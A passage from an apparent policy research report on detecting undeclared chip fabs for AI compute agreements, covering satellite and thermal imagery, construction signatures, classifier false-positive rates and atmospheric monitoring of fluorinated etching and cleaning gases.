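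Thermal images have been more useful for checking sites that analysts already knew about. *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a Stanford HAI seminar announcement, describes a project that combined images from the earlier HotSat-1 with optical images and open-source work. The team, which already knew the site's location and purpose, concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was now probably running. According to the announcement, one analyst can review about 100 km² a day, while commercial satellites photograph millions. For a suspected fab, thermal images from winter nights and weekends could show that the plant never stops, which would rule out many other kinds of factory. Baker and colleagues similarly expect infrared images to help find hidden data centres mainly in combination with inspections.

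### Other facilities with similar loads

Steady electricity demand only partly narrows the search for a fab, because many other facilities have it too. Koopmanschap and Barten list data centres, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigerated buildings and continuous-process factories among the customers whose load hardly changes between day and night. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Those mines average 75 MW, more than five times the size of plant B.

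At plant A's scale, the facilities most likely to be mistaken for a fab from their power use are big data centres and heavy industry. Teague and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW. Smelting aluminium takes around 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a smelter that makes 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW. However, its long halls full of hot metal look nothing like a fab in thermal images. Desalination plants can draw as much power as plant B. At a typical 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, one that produces 100,000 m³ of fresh water a day draws about 15 MW, though it has to be near salt water.

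Display factories are harder to rule out. Like fabs, they have cleanrooms and vacuum tools, use pure water and some of the same chemicals, and run day and night. Micron's environmental statement describes a fab's energy use as directly proportional to the size of its cleanroom. If something similar holds for display factories, power, water and heat would do little to help an analyst tell the two apart.

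Plant B also lacks the feature that makes data centres stand out, which is cooling equipment that is unusual for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for finding data centres comes from a test of an image classifier, which missed only the four data centres below that size. They attribute this pattern to cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 m², and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Plant B has about 36,000 m² of floor and a fourteenth of the data centre's power per square metre, so cooling towers on its roof would look ordinary. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to fabs, even though plant B is above it.

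### Keeping the load off the books

A builder can stay out of the grid's records by generating power on site. A few gas engines or one small turbine could supply plant B's 13 MW. But at 40% efficiency they would burn about 33 MW of fuel, all of which becomes heat. The plant would then need a fuel supply and would give off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power, some of it in hot exhaust that a thermal satellite can detect more easily than a cooling tower. Because a brief power interruption can ruin wafers, a plant with no grid connection would also need spare generators.

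An existing industrial connection is the better cover. If plant C's host is a display factory that already draws 100 MW, the new fab adds at most 13%, about as much as a new production line might add. If the fab takes over a cleanroom from a line that has closed, the total might not rise at all. The substation, cooling towers and water main would already be there, and even if the utility opened all its records, inspectors would find only a long-standing customer with ordinary bills.

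## Recognising a fab in satellite images

Power, water and heat may not be enough to identify a small fab, so an analyst also needs to recognise one by its buildings. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year states could be using satellite images to detect fab construction. Six of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance, but the comparison does not test whether it would still work as smaller amounts of computing power come to matter.

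### Learning from known fabs

Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, divides an analyst's work into learning about the site, getting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. Her example is a Chinese nuclear reactor at a known location. Someone looking for a secret fab has no location to start from, and so has to begin with fabs that nobody is hiding. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

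1. Collect images of known fabs, at several sizes and stages of construction, and of the factories that look most like them.
2. List the features that the fabs share and the other factories lack.
3. Search for large industrial buildings with those features.
4. Go back through older images to see when and how the builder put up each candidate.
5. Shortlist the sites that still look like fabs and do not appear on the list of declared plants.

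There are enough known fabs for a person to learn from. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) counts about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, including 95 in China after 2010. American environmental reviews are especially useful references because they label every building and give its size. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* lists much the same supporting buildings as the review of Micron's New York site, including a central utility plant, a substation, a gas plant and a water-treatment works. But the owners of these fabs wanted low costs and had no reason to hide, so many of the fabs are far larger than plant B, the small 7 nm-class fab with 6,000 m² of cleanroom.

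To search a large area cheaply, analysts look for changes in free, coarse images and then order sharp images of the spots that look interesting, a method Krawec calls tipping and cueing. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across. Sharper images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Even at $15, covering China's 9.6 million km² once would cost about $144 million.

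Plant B's main building, with its floor space on four levels, would be nearly 100 metres on each side. In a Sentinel-2 image it would fill about 100 pixels, enough to notice a new building but not to identify it. In an image with 50 cm pixels it would fill nearly 40,000.

### The parts of a fab from above

The main building is a wide hall with few windows. It is tall for a factory because it has service levels above and below the cleanroom. According to the CHIPS Program Office, each of Micron's New York fabs would stand 45 metres tall, more than double the height of Intel's, and cover about 111,000 m², twice the area of its cleanroom. An analyst can work out the height from the shadow. With the sun 40° above the horizon, a 45-metre building casts a 54-metre shadow and a 10-metre warehouse a 12-metre one. Fabs have few windows because photoresist reacts to daylight and sunshine makes it harder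 to keep the temperature steady. To check for windows, the analyst needs an image taken at an angle, since walls can't be seen from directly overhead.

A fab's exhaust equipment usually sits on the roof or along one side of the building. The tools give off acid, ammonia and solvent fumes. The fab keeps these in separate ducts because acids and ammonia react to form salts that clog pipes, and solvents can catch fire. The acid and ammonia fumes pass through scrubbers, which wash them out of the air, and the solvent fumes usually go to a unit that burns them. From above, this equipment appears as thick ducts, rows of large tanks or boxes, and a line of stacks.

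The central utility building holds the chillers, compressors and much of the electrical equipment. At Micron's site each one would be 22 metres tall and cover 41,000 m². The utility building is separate because its machinery vibrates. Structure magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* explains that designers have to isolate such equipment from the cleanroom and mount the pipes on springs. A plain hall beside a second large building full of cooling equipment, with pipes running between them, is stronger evidence of a fab than either building alone.

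The gas yard may be the most recognisable part of a large fab. Each of Micron's gas yards would cover about 42,000 m² and have 52-metre columns that would cast long shadows. The yard may belong to a different company from the fab. In Arizona, for example, TSMC's two gas suppliers are building their own plants at the west end of the site. Plant B might have no columns, because it could use tanks of liquid nitrogen instead, which hospitals and food factories also have.

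Chemical stores stand apart from the other buildings to limit the damage from a fire or leak. The CHIPS Program Office lists separate buildings at TSMC's site for chemicals that arrive by tanker lorry, for specialty gases and for hazardous waste. The analyst can look for unloading bays and low walls built around tanks to contain spills.

Fabs commonly have two power feeds, each with its own transformers, because outages are so expensive. The Texas grid failure in February 2021 shut several chip factories for weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million, according to VerWey. Counting overhead lines can miss a second feed, since cables may run underground, as the new ones to Micron's site would. Counting transformers works better, but plant B's would be small enough to put indoors.

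A fab's precautions against vibration are mostly hidden once the building is up. Micron, for example, would drill piers down to bedrock and pour thick slabs on top of them. VerWey notes that fabs need sites fairly isolated from highways, airports and railways. Isolation is only a weak clue, since Micron's site is close to a main railway line and the company plans to build a rail yard next to it.

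### Watching one go up

Building a fab takes long enough for satellites to photograph it many times. VerWey found that fabs took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 675 days in China between 2010 and 2020 and 918 days in the United States. These figures exclude time spent on planning and permits.

| Stage | What a satellite can see | Typical length |
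|---|---|---|
| Clearing and earthworks | Bare ground, fences, haul roads, heaps of fill, workers' car parks | Several months |
| Foundations, frame and walls | Piers, thick floors and roof trusses, then a closed shell | About a year |
| Fitting out | Cooling towers, ducts, scrubbers, tanks and transformers outside the shell | 12 to 18 months |
| Installing tools | Lorries and crates, if a satellite passes on the right day | 9 to 24 months |

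These stage lengths are rough. The lengths for the shell and the fitting out come from Micron's original plan, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron to begin work on USD100 billion New York megafab imminently* gives the range for equipment. The average fab still takes less than two years, because the stages overlap and many builders work faster than Micron. Some fabs take much longer. Construction Briefing reports a revised schedule in which Micron's first fab would take more than four years to build.

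Satellite images provide the most evidence between the pouring of the foundations and the closing of the roof, when the inside of the building is visible from above. Piers packed closely under a very thick floor suggest machines that can't tolerate vibration. Cleanroom floors often have a regular grid of holes that let air flow down to the level below, though the holes are usually less than a metre across and would be hard to make out even in the sharpest commercial images. Long trusses with few columns beneath them suggest a large open room. The supporting equipment, which arrives later, better distinguishes a fab from other buildings with strong floors. After that, according to the Micron review, most of the work takes place inside the shell, and little of it is visible except deliveries.

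An analyst who comes to the site years later can still study this stage in satellite archives. Sentinel-2 passes over most land about every five days, or 73 times during a year of exterior work. If clouds spoil two-thirds of the passes, about 24 usable images remain. These can date each stage but can't show the piers. Seeing the piers requires a sharper image that someone ordered in the right months, which is likely only for a well-known site. A builder who converts an existing hall skips the most revealing stage, except for any new floor the tools need.

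The Federation of American Scientists tested how well images track construction at a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An analyst can therefore use images to catch a false statement about a building site. But Khazna had publicly identified this site. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, little was visible there except two fenced yards and some storage units.

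### Factories that look like fabs

Data centres are fairly easy to rule out in a sharp image. The Federation of American Scientists says they usually have a large, pale, flat-roofed hall, rows of slim generators along its sides, clusters of cooling units and a substation. A fab may have all of these, but it also has acid scrubbers, nitrogen columns and chemical stores, which a data centre does not need. A data centre also needs far fewer people than a fab. Micron would have at least 2,000 manufacturing employees at each fab, and its four-fab campus would have 11,600 parking spaces. Warehouses have lorries and loading bays around their edges and little else.

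Battery factories have long halls with very dry rooms inside, so they have large dehumidifiers on their roofs. The equipment that recovers solvent from their coating lines could be mistaken for a fab's exhaust system. But battery plants need much less ultrapure water than fabs, and they don't usually have tall gas columns. Drug factories tend to consist of several smaller buildings, with steam boilers and with tanks for fermentation or solvents.

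Solar-cell factories are harder to distinguish from fabs. They etch silicon with acid and use some of the same dangerous gases, so they also have scrubbers, gas stores and waste treatment. Their halls are usually lower than a fab's, because solar cells tolerate more dust and vibration and the cleanroom doesn't need whole floors for fans and pumps. A site that also assembles panels may have pallets of them outside.

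Display factories can have every feature described above, including the stiff floor. The biggest ones differ from fabs in size, because they process sheets of glass about three metres across in halls several hundred metres long. Plants that make phone screens use smaller sheets and can be the size of an ordinary fab. Deliveries of glass may be the only thing in an image that distinguishes such a plant from a fab, and the analyst then has to turn to company records or people.

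LED factories and older chip fabs pose a different problem because they are semiconductor plants. If an agreement required states to declare only fabs capable of making AI chips, analysts would keep finding undeclared fabs, nearly all of them legal. Requiring states to declare every fab, whatever its node, would remove most of these false alarms and place little burden on them.

### Why images do not reveal the node or the output

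TSMC's Arizona site shows that a fab's exterior has little to do with its node. The company is copying its Fab 18 in Taiwan as closely as the site and local rules allow, and all three Arizona fabs follow that design. The first makes chips of the 4 and 5 nm classes. TSMC plans to use the second for 2 or 3 nm chips, and the third for 2 nm chips or something newer. A company can also change what a fab makes without altering its shell. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment Intel Ocotillo* describes Intel's proposal to do this by installing new tools in its existing Fab 42.

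Output is nearly as hard to judge, because the same building can hold different amounts of equipment. According to the Arizona review, the first fab would reach 50 to 70% of its full capacity if TSMC equipped it only with the tools it already had.

Images can suggest an upper limit on a fab's wafer starts. At the 1,900 m² of cleanroom per 1,000 monthly wafer starts that TSMC planned for Fab 18, a cleanroom of 6,000 m² could support about 3,200 starts per month. But the images show only the roof, so the analyst has to guess how much of the hall is cleanroom. Half the footprint is the right estimate for Micron, but a builder could fit in more by putting cleanrooms on two levels. The lower limit is zero, because the hall might be empty.

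Satellite images also don't show who owns or controls a fab. SemiAnalysis used them to show that some Chinese fabs under American restrictions stand next to unrestricted ones, as SMIC's two linked fabs do, but identifying who controls the buildings requires other evidence.

### What analysts have achieved with data centres

Most published work on comparable buildings concerns data centres. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations in satellite images. The local utility had already said that one would supply 150 megawatts (MW). The third looked about the same size, so the Federation assumed it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's later plans for another 150 MW. Images can also expose broken rules. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had been seeking permits for 15. The Federation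 notes that analysts could also have counted the turbines in satellite images.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, gets around this by starting with other evidence. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers find sites through news, rumours, permits and existing databases, then use images to estimate their size. In November 2025 their map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch was still adding sites, so this figure isn't a detection rate. But Epoch expects to miss obscure data centres, and says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

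Epoch estimates a data centre's power by counting the cooling units and measuring their fans. The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's result, depending on fan speed. For Colossus, the method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

The method can also distinguish buildings that look alike. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated a total of 286 MW for the four finished buildings with dense cooling.

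They also found signs that some of the buildings were running. Vapour hung over one cooling tower, and several fans had coloured ghost images around them. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* page uses the same clue for an American data centre. Fabs have cooling towers too, so an analyst could use it to tell a working plant from an empty shell. But nobody appears to have published a model that estimates wafer starts from a fab's visible equipment, and such an estimate would be much less precise than estimating a data centre's power from its cooling.

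Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. Capella Space's *ExxonMobil Singapore Chemical Plant* page shows the plant's metal pipes and process units as the brightest parts of a radar image. A fab's gas yard should stand out in the same way, but so would the pipes of any refinery. Radar may be most useful for following construction in cloudy regions. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar as a subject for future research on data centres, and there seems to be no published radar study of fabs.

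There also seems to be no published classifier for fabs, meaning software trained on labelled images to recognise them. For data centres, the Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual", although the classifier behind Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold missed only four sites in its test. Both can be right, because a classifier can do well on a chosen set of images and still be of little use for searching a whole country, where almost no buildings are data centres.

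A fab classifier would have few examples to learn from. If its developers set aside 60 known fabs for testing and it found 57, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 98% because the test is so small. The test also would not measure how well the classifier finds fabs that someone had tried to disguise.

### How many wrong sites a search would produce

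Suppose that a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings and one of them is a secret fab. A classifier finds fabs 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. These would be good results for such a varied class of building, but the classifier still flags about 500 wrong sites:

49,999 × 0.01 ≈ 500

The fab also has a 95% chance of being on the list, so the chance that any given flagged site is the fab is 0.95 ÷ 500.95, or about 1 in 530.

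A second cue could be a construction history that fits a fab. If 80% of fabs and 5% of other buildings pass this test, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, only 25 of the 500 wrong sites remain. The table also shows the effect of a third cue of the same quality.

| Tests a site must pass | Wrong sites left | Chance that the fab is still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the fab |
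|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 500 | 95% | about 1 in 530 |
| Classifier and second cue | 25 | 76% | about 1 in 34 |
| Classifier and two more cues | 1 or 2 | 61% | about 1 in 3 |

The list shrinks quickly, but each test can also wrongly exclude the fab. After three tests, the analyst will have excluded it about 40% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the cues being independent, but cues from the same image rarely are. Suppose that 100 of the 500 wrong sites are display factories and similar plants, and that these pass the second test as often as real fabs do. Then 80 of them pass, along with 20 of the other 400. That leaves 100 wrong sites instead of 25, and the chance that a listed site is the fab falls to about 1 in 130. Running the same classifier on next month's images would help even less, because it would mostly make the same mistakes. A good second cue comes from a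 different kind of evidence, such as a company's purchases or its job adverts.

A state doesn't have to cut the list so harshly at first. If a sharp image of each site costs $1,000 and an analyst spends half a day on it, checking all 500 costs $500,000 and takes about one analyst's working year. An intelligence service can easily afford that, so it makes more sense to use weak cues to decide which sites to look at first than to discard any. The list would still have to be cut before inspections, because no country would open 500 factories to inspectors on a 1-in-530 chance.

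None of this helps much in detecting plant C, the small fab inside an existing industrial complex. If its host is a display factory, the classifier might well flag the site for its gas yard and scrubbers. The analyst would then look more closely, correctly identify the display factory and rule the site out.

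## Measuring process gases in the air

Satellite images can show a plant's exhaust stacks, but an analyst needs air samples to learn what comes out of them. Fabs release small amounts of fluorine compounds that few other industries emit. Good instruments can measure these at a few parts per trillion (ppt). Scientists have used such measurements to trace illegal emissions to two Chinese provinces and a German leak to what is almost certainly a single factory.

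### Why fabs release fluorine compounds

An etching tool needs fluorine atoms because fluorine turns solid silicon into a gas that pumps can remove. Pure fluorine is toxic and corrosive, so fabs usually buy stable fluorine compounds and break them apart inside the tool in a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Common etching gases include carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), trifluoromethane (CHF3), octafluorocyclobutane (c-C4F8) and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6). Carbon-rich gases such as c-C4F8 also leave a thin film that protects the sides of a trench while the etch continues downwards.

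Deposition tools also need fluorine for cleaning. They coat their own chamber walls as well as the wafer, and the coating would eventually flake off onto the chips if it weren't removed. Fabs now clean the chambers mainly with nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), which has replaced much of the hexafluoroethane (C2F6) they once used.

Some of the gas passes through the tool intact, and some of the fragments recombine into new compounds, so CF4 is hard to avoid. Under the default factors of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, each kilogram of c-C4F8 used in etching produces about 100 grams of CF4. Even C4F6, a substitute that breaks down quickly in the air, produces about 60 grams. Abatement units burn the exhaust or pass it through another plasma, then wash out the acids that form. A burner can also make CF4 when fluorine reacts with its fuel, according to Semiconductor Digest.

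Most of these gases last for centuries or longer in the atmosphere. The CF4 and C2F6 figures below come from *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024). The NF3 figures come from *Climate Neutrality by 2050* (Engel and Meixner, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency.

| Gas | Main use in a fab | Lifetime in the air | Background level | Main sources outside chip fabs |
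|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | Etching | 50,000 years | 86 ppt (2020) | Aluminium smelters |
| C2F6 | Etching, older chamber cleaning | 10,000 years | 4.9 ppt (2020) | Aluminium smelters, display factories |
| NF3 | Chamber cleaning | More than 500 years | 4.0 ppt (February 2025) | Display and solar-cell factories |
| SF6 | Etching | About 1,000 years | About 12 ppt | Electrical switchgear |

These long lifetimes help an analyst because the gas doesn't decay on its way to a distant instrument. They also let scientists calculate global emissions from the yearly rise in the background. But the background contains decades of emissions from around the world, and a fab's plume has to stand out against it. Global CF4 emissions of about 15,000 tonnes a year raise the background by roughly 1 ppt annually, so it should now be about 92 ppt.

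### From an air sample to a source region

The best measurements come from stations in the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network. At the network's Taunus Observatory, on a hilltop near Frankfurt, a steel tube draws in air from 12 metres above the ground. An instrument called a Medusa collects the trace gases in very cold traps. It then sends them through a long column, where different compounds travel at different speeds (gas chromatography), and identifies each by the mass of its fragments (mass spectrometry). It measures a standard gas of known composition after every two air samples, which leaves time for up to 14 air samples a day.

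Engel and Meixner report that repeated measurements of the standard at Taunus scatter by about 0.3% for SF6 and 1.5% for NF3. NF3 is harder to measure because it is scarce, boils at −129 °C and is difficult to separate from carbon dioxide.

To find a source, scientists look for pollution events, which are short rises above the background, and work out where the air came from. Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, did this with measurements from 22 European stations. For every hour at each station, a computer model released 20,000 imaginary particles and followed them backwards through the recorded winds for up to 30 days. The results show how much a kilogram of gas from any part of the map would raise the concentration at each station. A second step, called inverse modelling, estimates the emissions from the equation

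y = Hx + b

Here y is the list of measured concentrations, b is the background, x is the emissions from each part of the map, and H is the wind model's estimate of how sensitive each measurement is to those emissions. Many emissions maps would fit the measurements about equally well, so the method starts with a guess and adjusts it only as far as the data justify.

Meixner and colleagues initially assumed that Germany's estimated SF6 emissions were spread evenly over the country. The measurements instead pointed to a hot spot in the southwest, which emitted between 29 and 59 tonnes a year from 2020 to 2023. Their model has a grid of about 25 km, but they calculated the hot spot's emissions for an area about 130 km across. That area contains the only factory in Europe that makes and recycles SF6. The air measurements narrowed the search to this area, but identifying the factory required knowledge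 of the industry.

The factory's operator had reported emissions of only 56 kg a year, according to an open letter from the campaign group Umweltinstitut München (2025). The state government has since acted, although the leaks were not yet fully closed in September 2026, as Spiegelsberger (2026) reports in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*. In one respect, this precedent is encouraging for detecting a secret fab, because the measurements exposed a source missing from official figures.

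Nearby stations made the location and the yearly estimates more reliable, but the hot spot usually showed up without them. Engel and Meixner report that without any of the German stations, the estimates for the hot spot were still 32 ± 24, 47 ± 20 and 41 ± 18 tonnes for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The hot spot effectively disappeared only in 2023, when leaving out the stations lowered the estimate from 29 ± 11 tonnes to 2 ± 17 tonnes. A separate model that used just three German stations also showed the hot spot in 2020 and 2021, but with emissions about half as high.

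The NF3 measurements at Taunus suggest that air monitoring could miss a fab. Engel and Meixner found only three NF3 pollution events there in more than two years, with rises of around half a ppt or less and no obvious pattern in where the air came from. They considered this too little data to estimate emissions. Germany's main cluster of commercial fabs, around Dresden, is nearly 400 km from the station.

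East Asia has fewer stations for its size, and its emission maps are coarser. Gosan, an important station on the South Korean island of Jeju, often receives air from eastern China. Choi, Western and colleagues (2026) used its measurements to make the first regional estimates of halon-2402, a banned ozone-depleting gas, in East Asia from 2008 to 2023. But Gosan is not very sensitive to emissions from western China. An and colleagues added nine stations inside China, which let them divide emissions of CF4 and C2F6 among seven large regions. Their estimates for some regions jumped from year to year, possibly because there were too few measurements.

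### The CFC-11 case

The best-known success of this method involved CFC-11, a chemical that manufacturers used in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had banned its production worldwide by 2010. After that, the only legitimate emissions should have been slowly declining leaks from old foam and equipment.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a northern source, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in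 eastern Asia.

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used pollution events at Gosan and at Hateruma, a Japanese island, to locate the source more precisely. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which together are nearly as large as Germany. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the region accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Scientists could not locate the source of the rest, partly because much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

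The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China in 2018, soon after Montzka's results came out and before the second paper. They found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers, an industry that anyone familiar with the gas would have suspected. They could also identify individual companies, which was not possible from the air measurements.

The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the increase began. But the new emissions had gone undiscovered for about five years, and it took another year for anyone to publish their location. With a similar delay, a state could use a secret fab for years before anyone located it.

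A search for a fab would also lack two advantages that the CFC-11 scientists had. Almost any new emission of CFC-11 was suspicious, whereas most emissions of CF4 are legal and come from known industries. The CFC-11 source was also much larger: without abatement, a small fab such as plant B would emit about two tonnes of CF4 a year, or 1/3,500 of the extra CFC-11 from eastern China.

### How far away plant B would be detectable

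The two-tonne estimate comes from the simplest method in the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, which assigns 0.9 kg of CF4 to each square metre of silicon that a fab processes without abatement. Plant B uses 32,000 wafers a year, each with an area of 0.0707 m²:

32,000 × 0.0707 × 0.9 ≈ 2,000 kg

This figure is rough, and real emissions before abatement could plausibly be a few times higher or lower. A 7 nm-class process has many more etching steps than the processes of 2006, which would raise emissions, but newer tools waste less gas, which would lower them. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of F-GHGs Emission Estimates*, argue that the 2006 defaults overestimate emissions from Korean plants with modern abatement.

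The standard way to estimate how a plume thins out is the Gaussian plume model. For a source near the ground and an instrument directly downwind, the rise in concentration is

C = Q / (π u σy σz)

Q is the emission rate, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards. Two tonnes a year is 0.063 grams a second. With a wind of 5 metres a second and ordinary cloudy weather over open country, a common set of formulas gives a σy of about 570 m and a σz of about 150 m at 10 km. The concentration there is then 47 billionths of a gram of CF4 per cubic metre of air, or about 13 ppt.

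| Distance downwind | Rise without abatement (2 tonnes a year) | Rise with 95% abatement (0.1 tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 125 ppt | 6 ppt |
| 10 km | 13 ppt | 0.6 ppt |
| 100 km | 0.9 ppt | 0.05 ppt |

The values for 100 km are optimistic. The formulas come from experiments over much shorter distances, and over long distances changes in the wind can spread the gas several times more widely than the formulas predict.

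Whether an instrument can detect these rises depends on its precision. If it measures CF4 as consistently as the instrument at Taunus measures SF6, single readings will scatter by about 0.3% of 92 ppt, or 0.28 ppt. A rise of three times that, about 0.8 ppt, would be reasonably convincing. Without abatement, plant B would be obvious at 10 km and barely detectable at 100 km. With 95% abatement, it would be clear at 2 km, hard to detect at 10 km and impossible to detect at 100 km.

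NF3 may be a better gas to look for than CF4 because its background is so low that the 1.5% scatter amounts to only 0.06 ppt. An instrument can therefore detect a much smaller release of it. But cleaning systems that make the plasma outside the chamber typically break up about 98% of the NF3 before it reaches the exhaust, and abatement destroys most of what remains.

An experiment in South Korea shows that detection at longer distances is possible under good conditions. *Investigating Regional Halocarbon Emissions* (Müller, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team released two unusual gases in Seoul and detected both at sites 138, 320 and 490 km away. Unlike someone looking for a secret fab, the team had gases that were almost absent from background air and could time the releases and sampling to suit the wind.

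A fixed station also has to be downwind of the plant. At 100 km, the main part of plant B's plume would be about 10 km wide, and a circle with a 100 km radius is 628 km around. If the wind blew equally often from every direction, the station would be in the main part of the plume less than 2% of the time.

The same method gives emissions of about 15 tonnes of CF4 a year for Plant A, the commercial-scale fab, without abatement. That is roughly as many molecules as in the 30 tonnes of SF6 from the German hot spot, so a dense network might well detect it. With 95% abatement, the plant's plume would add only about 0.35 ppt at 100 km.

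The builder therefore has a strong reason to install good abatement, and the equipment is ordinary. South Korea's chip and display industries cut their emissions around 2024 by running more of it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *6.9 Million Tons of Greenhouse Gases Emitted Last Year*. But installed equipment can fail or stand idle. Rust, Vollmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* that world emissions of CHF3 (HFC-23) in 2015–2019 were higher than companies' reported abatement implied. A hidden fab that lost its abatement for a week would emit at 20 times its usual rate, but this would help detection only if someone was sampling downwind that week.

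### Other sources of the same gases

Aluminium smelters are the largest problem with using CF4 to detect a fab, because they emit the gas when the smelting process becomes unstable. An and colleagues estimate that China emitted 8,300 tonnes of CF4 in 2021, with a likely range of 7,700 to 8,900. The uncertainty of 600 tonnes either way equals the emissions of 300 plant Bs without any abatement. An analyst also couldn't look for an excess over official figures, because China's reported emissions were only 34 to 41% of the measured ones over the years An and colleagues could compare.

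The mixture of gases is more informative than the amount of any one. An and colleagues report that smelters generally emit less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for each tonne of CF4, while chip and display factories emit more than 0.4. The ratio was close to 0.1 in northwestern China, where smelting is concentrated. In the east, which has smelters as well as chip and display factories, it averaged 0.28. But a new fab that cleans its chambers with NF3 may emit little C2F6, so its ratio could be closer to a smelter's. Measuring NF3 as well would help, since smelters don't use it.

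SF6 and CHF3 (HFC-23) are even less useful for a regional search because other sources emit so much of both. The world emitted about 9,000 tonnes of SF6 in 2018, according to *Repurposing of F-gases*, and leaking electrical equipment was a major source. A fab's own substation may also contain SF6. CHF3 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* puts emissions from eastern China alone at 5,600 tonnes in 2023.

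None of the common fab gases is unique to fabs, whereas a nuclear inspector can look for traces such as enriched uranium, which have few innocent explanations. Display factories are again the hardest to rule out. They etch and clean with the same families of gases, and An and colleagues group them with chip plants because their gas ratios are so similar. Solar-cell factories also use NF3.

### Searching a country and checking one site

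Searching all of China for plant B would take about 300 stations if each covered a radius of 100 km and no two areas overlapped. An and colleagues used nine. The larger network would still miss a plant with good abatement. A government hiding a fab would also control the stations on its territory, and could move them, close them or alter their data.

A country would find it harder to influence monitoring stations in neighbouring countries, but their data isn't always public. Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant* reports that 18 months of CHF3 measurements from Gosan disappeared from AGAGE's website after a reporter asked about them. The researchers did not explain why. An agreement that relied on such data would need to settle in advance who could see it.

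For a wide search, then, air measurements are mainly useful for detecting large plants with poor abatement or checking a country's reported total emissions. They are much more promising when satellite images or another source have already identified a site. Someone could fill one flask upwind of the plant and another downwind on the same day, and send both to a laboratory. Subtracting the upwind result from the downwind one removes the background and most of the pollution from distant smelters. At 2 km, even plant B with 95% abatement would add about 6 ppt of CF4, some 20 times the instrument's scatter. The sampler would need to return several times, because the wind might carry the plume to one side of the flask or over it.

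Scientists can also measure how much gas a factory emits without going inside. Rust and colleagues did this for CHF3 from a chemical plant in the Netherlands. They released a known amount of a rare tracer gas about 22 km from the Cabauw measuring tower and compared the rises in the two gases there:

factory's emissions = tracer release rate × (rise in factory's gas ÷ rise in tracer), with both rises measured by mass

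A tracer gas released close to the factory spreads out in much the same way as the gas being measured, so the calculation does not need a detailed model of the wind. However, someone has to release the tracer there, which would be risky in a hostile country.

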